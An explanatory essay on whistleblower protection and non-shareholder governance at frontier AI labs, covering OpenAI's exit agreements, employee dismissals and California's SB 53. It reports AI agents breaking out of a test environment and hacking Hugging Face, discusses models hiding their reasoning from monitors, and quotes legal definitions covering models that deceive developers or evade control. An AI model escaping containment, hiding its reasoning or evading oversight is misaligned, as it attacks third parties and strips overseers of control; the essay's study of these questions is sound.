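# Whistleblower protections and non-shareholder governance as safety criteria for frontier AI labs

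## Why would whistleblower protection or a lab's ownership say anything about safety?

Outside observers look for whistleblower protection and non-shareholder governance when they judge how responsibly a frontier lab develops artificial intelligence. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others in America, Europe and China. Whistleblower protection means an employee can report a danger without suffering for it. Non-shareholder governance means a body without a financial stake in the company, such as a nonprofit or a trust, has power over its board or its decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a recurring report in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, covers both in one of its six domains, with one indicator for a company's legal structure and three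 for its treatment of whistleblowers.

The case for treating whistleblower protection and non-shareholder governance as safety criteria is indirect, since neither repairs a dangerous model. It rests on the fact that the people who know about a danger are inside the company, and the people who decide on a release gain money from it.

### What insiders know, and why they keep quiet

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. According to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, the report can go to the employer, a government body such as a regulator, or the public, usually through the press.

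Outsiders get the finished model and whatever documents the company publishes about it, but not the tests it ran and didn't report, the incidents during internal use, or the disputes between safety and product teams over launch dates. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, made this the main point of an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that labs hold a great deal of private information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. American states have since passed laws that require some disclosure, but even professional graders still depend on what the companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently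 verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that a catastrophic risk could emerge long before release, while only the lab's own staff are using the model.

The available figures come from other industries, where whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-founded nonprofit that supports people who report from inside AI companies. These figures apply only loosely to AI safety, because fraud has a legal definition and usually leaves a financial trail, whereas two competent engineers can disagree about whether the same test result is dangerous.

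Insiders still have good reasons to keep quiet. They may face retaliation, which is any harm an employer does to someone for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. Transformer notes that most of OpenAI's staff work at will, which in American law means the company can dismiss them at any time for nearly any reason the law does not forbid. Lab employees also commonly hold unvested equity, shares or options that become theirs only if they stay for a set period, so dismissal can cost them a large sum in equity as well as their salary. Contracts can also discourage them from speaking. OpenAI's exit agreements made two kinds notorious in 2024: non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid revealing confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the company, even with information that is already public.

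Whistleblower law makes certain reports protected disclosures, meaning that nobody may lawfully punish the person who made them. A company can promise something similar in its own policy. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the core case as an employee who notices that his employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. A lab employee's worry often doesn't fit that case well, because a model can be alarmingly capable without anyone having broken a law. For this reason, the signatories of the 2024 letter asked the companies to commit to allowing risk-related criticism, providing an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, supporting a culture of open criticism, and not retaliating against people who go public with confidential information after other processes have failed.

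### Who profits when a model ships

Even if a warning gets through, the people who receive it may well have a financial reason to discount it. In an ordinary company, directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully, to the corporation and its shareholders. The Future of Life Institute says it grades legal structure because an ordinary for-profit form may compel managers to put shareholders' returns first, even where the company's activity poses a significant risk to society.

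Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its seven founders together hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, by the estimate in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A safety delay that lowered that price by 1% would cost them about $1.5 billion on paper. They also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), which at $83 a share comes to nearly $2 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens their personal motive to avoid such a delay but does not reduce the company's own need for money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the share prospectus by the blogger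 thezvi, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Commercial pressure can affect safety testing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, recounts how OpenAI "pressured" its safety team to "speed through" testing to meet a launch date. A nonprofit board oversaw OpenAI at the time, so the episode is also evidence against relying on a governance structure to protect routine testing.

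Non-shareholder governance aims to give final authority to people whose wealth does not depend on what they decide. It mainly uses two legal forms, the nonprofit and the trust. A nonprofit has no owners, may not pay out its profits, and must use its money for its stated purpose. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for other people or for a purpose, not for their own benefit. A nonprofit oversees OpenAI, and Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees choose directors.

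### One missing test result

A hypothetical case illustrates how much the two features depend on each other. An evaluator at a lab tests whether a new model can break into a water utility's control network, and it succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. Two days before the release, she reads the summary that the company's leaders will use to decide whether to release the model. It reports 0 of 20, which was the result for an earlier version. She cannot tell whether the error was deliberate.

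Suppose an employee works at a lab with neither whistleblower protections nor non-shareholder governance. She can be fired at will, holds shares that vest next spring and has signed an NDA. She mentions to her manager a second figure that is not in the summary, and the manager tells her that the summary is final. The model ships, and nobody outside the company learns about the second figure.

If a lab has whistleblower protection but ordinary shareholder ownership, it is not allowed to punish an employee for reporting that a release is unsafe. Her report still goes to the executives who wanted the release, or to directors who answer to shareholders. They might act on it out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit. If they do not, she can turn to a regulator or a newspaper, but a regulator helps only if it has the power to stop the release or penalize the company for it.

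Or suppose a lab has a majority of disinterested directors who can delay any launch, but staff have no safe way to reach them. The directors then get all their information from management, the people they are supposed to check. They do their job and ask for the test results, but the summary they read shows 0 of 20, so they approve the launch.

If a lab has both whistleblower protection and non-shareholder governance, the correct figure of 6 of 20 reaches directors who lose nothing by waiting. They can demand the full test log, postpone the launch and replace a chief executive who misled them. They can also decide that 6 of 20 is tolerable, and the combination doesn't ensure that they are right.

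It matters a great deal who receives a whistleblower's report. When Transformer examined OpenAI's reporting channels in late 2025, they ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. The Future of Life Institute looks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as one that goes straight to a board committee. Protection can also depend on an evaluator's contract. Labs hire outside firms to test their models, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill of that name could leave these contracted evaluators without protection.

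### What a lab gives up

Whistleblower protections and non-shareholder governance are meant to make a lab safer directly, but outsiders also read them as evidence of what its leaders care about. As evidence, what the company gives up to adopt them matters more than how they work. Every lab has a reason to claim that it puts safety first, whether or not it does, so the claim alone tells outsiders nothing. Game theorists call this cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that a company without the commitment would find too expensive to copy. Much of the theory comes from the study of war, which *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* observes can result when credible signals are impossible. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* argues that a party that cares less about an issue will not make large sacrifices for it, so making them distinguishes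 the committed. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies the same worry to AI companies under the name of fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it stands for.

A mission statement is very easy to fake, and writing the mission into the company's legal form may make it only slightly harder. If a company can revoke a commitment, the commitment is credible roughly to the extent that revoking it would hurt the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with the stated purpose of a positive impact on society and the environment, and quietly dropped the status thirteen months later.

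Publishing a whistleblowing policy is also easy, since the document describes a procedure and need not reveal any trade secrets. An outsider therefore learns more from a company's refusal to publish than from publication. When the law requires a feature, having it no longer signals a company's commitment to safety. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. Such a channel may work very well, but uncommitted companies have to install one too.

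Other parts cost real money or real power, though not all at the same time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI by the way the sender pays:

- "Tying hands" is a public promise that is expensive to break. A published anti-retaliation pledge belongs here, if employees or journalists can catch the company breaking it.
- Sunk costs fall due at the start, like the fee for setting up an outside hotline. For a frontier lab that is small change.
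- Installment costs come later. A lab that frees former employees from non-disparagement terms pays each time one of them gives a damaging interview, and it cannot know the bill in advance.
- Reducible costs fall due at the start, but the sender can earn them back. Trained investigators fit, if AIWI's founder Karl Koch is right that good internal reporting catches problems before they grow into crises.

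Waiving the gag clauses is therefore a far better signal than setting up the hotline. The fourth demand of the 2024 letter would go further by letting employees reveal confidential material after other routes have failed. Transformer reports that executives fear staff would give away trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and that fear is a fair indication of what labs would risk by agreeing.

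Giving up control of board seats ought to be the biggest sacrifice, because founders and investors who do it lose the power to get their way when safety and money conflict. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests and lower the value of their shares. Buyers seem not to have minded, since Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. Investors may have been willing to pay for restraint. They may instead expect the trust never to cost them anything, in which case the sacrifice was smaller than it looks, or they may have cared more about the company's growth. The price alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

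### Disinterested control, founder control and benefit status

Three arrangements are easy to confuse, because each of them loosens the hold of ordinary shareholders. They do quite different things.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What those people gain from a release |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested control | A nonprofit or trustees with power over the board | Nothing, if they hold no shares |
| Founder control | Founders whose special shares outvote everyone else's | Often billions of dollars |
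| Public benefit corporation (PBC) status | The same directors as before, with a wider duty | Whatever they gained before |

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. This gives directors more to consider, but it does not add anyone to the board or change who chooses its members.

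Anthropic has all three, which is one reason for the confusion. It is a PBC. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven founders hold a single Class F share through their own company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. A single Class T share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. On thezvi's reading, the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. If fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share lapses, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

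The safety argument for the trust does not apply to the founders' share. Founder control frees a leader from impatient investors, but whether that helps or harms safety depends on whether the leader cares about it. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, also concentrated power in its founder when it went public, and few people would consider that a safety measure.

An organization without shareholders may still be only partly disinterested. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has no shareholders, but in October 2025 it held equity in the company worth about $130 billion. Its charitable budget therefore rises and falls with the value of the business it is meant to restrain.

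### The case for ordinary shareholders

There is a reasonable argument that oversight by trustees is no better than the usual oversight by shareholders. Shareholders can vote directors out, sue them or sell their shares, and trustees face much less of that pressure. Anthropic's sitting trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company. A board that chooses its own members can be wrong for years, or grow friendly with the managers it oversees, before anyone can object. The signatories of the 2024 letter did not want to leave safety to the market, but they did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough either.

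Some shareholders sometimes push for more caution than management wants. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the matter at its annual meetings. Securities law can also help by requiring disclosure. The prospectus that Anthropic had to file before it could sell shares to the public contains about 94 pages of risks, including misaligned behaviour by its own models.

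The Meta case is stronger evidence against founder control than against disinterested trustees, because Mark Zuckerberg's special shares let him outvote the activists. The larger problem is that shareholders and courts discipline a company through its losses, and a company cannot lose more than it has. Once it is bankrupt, further harm to other people costs its shareholders nothing. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, International Business Times reports. Courts also tend to act after the damage is done, and regulators can enforce only existing rules.

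This dispute is about who should have the power to stop a release. It barely affects the argument for whistleblower protection, because a regulator, a judge or an activist shareholder would need the evaluator's 6-of-20 result as much as a trustee would.

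## What has happened to lab employees who spoke out?

Several lab employees have lost their jobs after raising concerns, though their employers nearly always give another reason. Many more have spoken out and stayed, and some who warned their executives were not punished but got no useful answer. OpenAI's history is the best documented, and much of it concerns the contracts the company gave departing employees.

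### OpenAI's exit agreements

The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the central passage on his blog the same day. The agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it after signing, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

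The threat was powerful because it came when employees were leaving, after they had earned their shares. A recruit who dislikes a contract can turn down the job without losing anything she already owns. But a departing employee who earned $300,000 a year and held $2 million in vested equity, for example, could lose more than six years' salary by refusing to sign, while signing would only let her keep what she thought was already hers. The secrecy clause also kept new recruits from learning what they would have to sign when they left.

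Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded within a day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so, and said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Company documents that Piper published soon afterwards bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, though he may have signed them without understanding how his staff would use that power. The threat of losing equity can silence people without being carried out, so the fact that OpenAI never cancelled any is weak evidence of how many people it silenced.

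On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company was releasing "a majority" of them from their non-disparagement terms. The release excluded people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. Outsiders could not easily check who remained bound, because those people had promised not to discuss their agreements.

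At least one researcher refused to accept additional confidentiality obligations when he left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo had quit after losing trust in the company's leadership, and because he refused, he could explain his reasons to reporters.

### The 2024 letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, according to VentureBeat, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). Its four demands covered contracts, an anonymous reporting channel, a culture of open criticism, and protection for people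 who go public as a last resort. OpenAI's exit agreements had violated the demand about contracts, which included a ban on using vested equity to punish criticism over risks. The signatories accepted that staff who criticise a company openly should normally still protect its trade secrets.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by saying it was proud of its safety record, agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, found the letter disappointing because the signatories wrote about contracts instead of warning the public about dangers such as misinformation and loss of control. But people who still face a penalty for describing particular dangers have a good reason to write about the penalty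 first.

In June, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. A letter to the agency's chair followed on 1 July. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive federal rights, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). The complaint went to the SEC because the agency has rules against non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that discourage employees or investors from bringing it concerns. It was about access to the authorities and did not depend on any model being dangerous.

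The outcome of the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC remains unclear. In The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether an investigation had begun. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI to ask how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, how each had ended, whether employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The SEC appears never to have announced a case over OpenAI's employee agreements, though it could have closed an inquiry without publicity. According to CapEdge, Altman said that summer that the company had already removed both the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity.

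Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained them and said that their routine use conflicted with its mission. It began removing them, told people who had signed them that they could disclose this, and promised not to enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Outsiders were already judging Anthropic as the more cautious company, generally without knowing about these agreements.

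### Arbitration at Meta

A company can also enforce silence through private arbitration, in which an arbitrator rather than a judge hears the dispute. Employees usually agree to it in a contract long before any dispute arises, and the hearings are normally closed to the public.

Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to arbitration over her memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025. The arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book because of the non-disparagement terms in her severance agreement, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta calls the book false and defamatory and says it dismissed her for poor performance. Because a non-disparagement clause forbids true criticism as well as false, the arbitrator did not have to decide whether the book was accurate.

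The memoir is about Facebook's executives and the company's dealings with China, not AI safety, but the same clause and procedure would work just as well against an evaluator who had seen a model break into a water utility.

### Dismissals with two explanations

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. After a major security incident, he had also sent the board a memo about the company's weak protection against espionage, and HR had given him a formal warning for it. By his account, as reported in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI told him that the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned again. He was concerned about theft of OpenAI's technology,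 which bears on AI safety because someone who steals a model need not keep the developer's safeguards.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who worked on product safety. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release by the campaign group Demand Progress that relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, she had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Her warnings were about harm to users, including children, and had little to do with the catastrophic risks named in the 2024 letter.

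Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI who now heads an AI safety think tank, is suing the company. He says it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports that he filed the suit in a California state court in June 2026 and claims his work on guardrails for Grok made him a target for the company's leaders. A court has yet to test his allegations.

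An employee fired after giving a warning was not necessarily fired because of it. She may have been right about the danger and still have broken a rule. But an employer that wants to get rid of a critic can also look for a rule she has broken, and may easily find one in a large company with strict confidentiality policies.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. After the attack, lab employees published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for advanced AI development to slow down so that safety work could catch up. More than 1,100 employees signed it, according to The Next Web, compared with 13 signatories for the 2024 letter. Three researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’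 safety efforts* put the number from OpenAI at nearly 400.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September. He warned that some people in the field saw a real possibility that the systems they were building would cause human extinction. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing.

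These cases do not show that speaking out has become safe. The petition asked the whole industry to slow down and revealed no secrets, and each person signed alongside a thousand others. Coxon had already given up his job. An employee who reports that her own employer is about to release a model on the basis of a faulty test is much more exposed, because she is accusing particular colleagues and her evidence is usually confidential.

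Two OpenAI employees had sent a warning of that more specific kind months before the attack, when they e-mailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the newspaper report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no security protocols. The two employees spoke to reporters anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss the matter.

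The report does not describe any punishment of the two. Their e-mails reached the right people but changed nothing, and a ban on retaliation cannot fix that. Other employees had a similar experience when they raised concerns about how OpenAI protects its secrets. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that staff had taken such concerns to executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

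The ignored e-mails may still matter in court, because a written warning to executives is good evidence of what a company knew, if prosecutors can obtain it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it "knowingly" developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

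### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on keeping models open to human monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can check it for signs of bad behaviour. Some newer designs would let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. In August Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build such designs, and he discussed the idea with a board member.

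Balesni also sent the proposal to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Balesni says he removed company secrets first and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak had a separate reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, had hired Greenblatt to help with its outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had made Korbak the technical contact for that investigation.

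On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies that he leaked anything to The Information, and the researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

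According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ. Balesni said he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said she was told that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

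OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with METR. It denies firing people for raising concerns, and said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the letter the three published afterwards. Its spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's e-mail access in itself, which makes it less clear what Wang did wrong.

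OpenAI has secrets worth protecting. Even Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR staff much the same access as its own employees, told those employees not to discuss model architectures with them. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers for planting it. The three researchers may well have broken a communications rule. But OpenAI has not published its evidence and, by their account, has not given them a written explanation, so outsiders have little basis to judge whether the rule was the real reason.

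The dispute also shows a problem with any promise not to retaliate. A design that hides a model's reasoning is both a safety problem and a trade secret, and an employee can hardly explain the danger without describing some of the design. An employer can therefore keep its promise not to punish safety concerns, as it understands it, and still dismiss the person who raised one for mishandling information. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, so employees would at least know in advance what is allowed.

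Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. The representatives noted that the company's earlier reply, on 31 August, had left out the two employees' warnings about testing.

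The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to exclude outside investigators, but it did not. In November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms still limit what employees can achieve by talking to the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, explains that Apollo Research, another of the four, may publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined.

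### When no cases are known

Counting the employees each lab is known to have punished is a poor way to rank labs, because a low count is weak evidence of good treatment. For example, two labs might each have ten employees a year who report a danger. At one lab, managers investigate all ten reports and punish nobody. At the other, they fire three of the ten employees, who each sign a non-disparagement agreement in return for severance pay. Newspapers would report no punishments at either lab.

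In early 2024, the public knew of no conflict over OpenAI's exit agreements, largely because of the agreements themselves. Private arbitration can also hide a dispute, as can an official reason for dismissal that omits the employee's warning. Fear can keep the number of known cases low without anyone losing a job. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If he is right, OpenAI could have fewer known cases in 2027 because its employees have stopped reporting concerns.

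The public record can also make labs look worse than they are. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to call a journalist, so successful reports rarely become public. A company that attracts as much press as OpenAI will also have more of its disputes exposed than one that gets less coverage. Former employees who criticise a lab by name and keep their equity are better evidence of a healthy culture than an absence of public complaints, because their criticism shows that people can speak. But they have already left, so their experience may not reassure current employees whose shares have yet to vest.

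## What does the law protect a lab employee for reporting?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who warns about a dangerous but lawful model may have no protection. California partly closed this gap in January 2026, and Illinois will follow in January 2027. General whistleblower laws in the European Union and Britain also cover AI companies.

### The gap in American law

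Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how it has dealt with one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, usually after a scandal. The Enron fraud led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. The 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects and sometimes rewards people who report securities violations to the SEC.

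Anthropic's employees gained Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company went public. An evaluator there who found false test results in a report to investors could invoke it. Her case would be much weaker if the false results had gone only to the company's executives, because no shareholder would have relied on them.

Small differences in wording can decide who gets protection. According to Gitau and colleagues, two senators who wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower clause later complained that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had been dismissed because of narrow readings. Many of those employees lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress changed the wording in 2010.

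Federal civil servants have a broader right. They may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. A scientist who tests AI models for a government agency therefore has a protection that a scientist doing the same tests at OpenAI lacks. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had told the government in June 2026 that the company's agents could escape and attack Hugging Face.

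Protections vary by state. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but protects only reports of illegal conduct.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 puts new legal duties on labs, and any employee may report a breach of those duties under section 1102.5. It also protects a smaller group of employees for reporting certain dangers, even if nobody has broken a law.

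The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out the duties of frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though an analysis by the California Assembly notes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

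These duties make many more reports lawful. If a product engineer learns that his company's published safety report is false, he can tell the Attorney General, because publishing it was probably illegal. But he may not know whether the law applies to his employer, since companies rarely reveal how much computing power they use. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, though others have probably qualified since.

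Only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a danger that is still legal. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a copy of the statute, defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model theft that leads to harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A broad reading would include most security engineers, because they work to prevent theft, but a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. A court may eventually settle this, but until then an employee has to guess whether she is covered before she reports a danger.

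She must also be reporting the right kind of danger. It has to be specific and substantial, and it has to result from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, with the model contributing materially by doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
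- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition has some odd results. An incident that would injure exactly 50 people is too small to count. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the attack does not count as the model's own cyberattack, however many people die. If a model would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over several years, the danger may not count. The statute sets no minimum probability, so an evaluator who sees a 1% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people cannot tell from the text whether that risk is "material". It helps that she needs only reasonable cause to believe her report meets the definition, but the Institute for Law & AI still expects the high threshold to discourage people from reporting.

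### Whom a Californian employee may tell

A covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the full list, which does not include journalists. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

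SB 53 does not protect reports to outside safety organisations either. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had discussed his proposal about unreadable model reasoning with a board member and with a scientist at Redwood Research. The law could protect the conversation with the board member if it revealed a catastrophic danger, but it would not protect the message to Redwood even if that revealed the same danger.

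Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This could have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring during tests. If they had used such a channel, the board would have had to see their warning.

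The statute requires the channel to be "reasonable" but does not define the word, so a company could let its in-house lawyers run it despite their conflict of interest. The statute also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the test.

Under SB 53, an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. An employee who is sincere but careless may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if her employer finds out who she is and retaliates.

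### Proving retaliation, and what it costs the employer

SB 53 is strongest in its rules on proof. Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator three weeks after she goes to the Attorney General, claiming she broke a rule about confidential messages. She first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning one of the reasons for her dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, a company would have to bring its evidence to court instead of just mentioning a broken policy to the press.

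She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could return her to her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the company may have to pay her lawyers.

California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. Damages in a private suit are a more serious deterrent than the fine, but the employee has to bring the suit herself.

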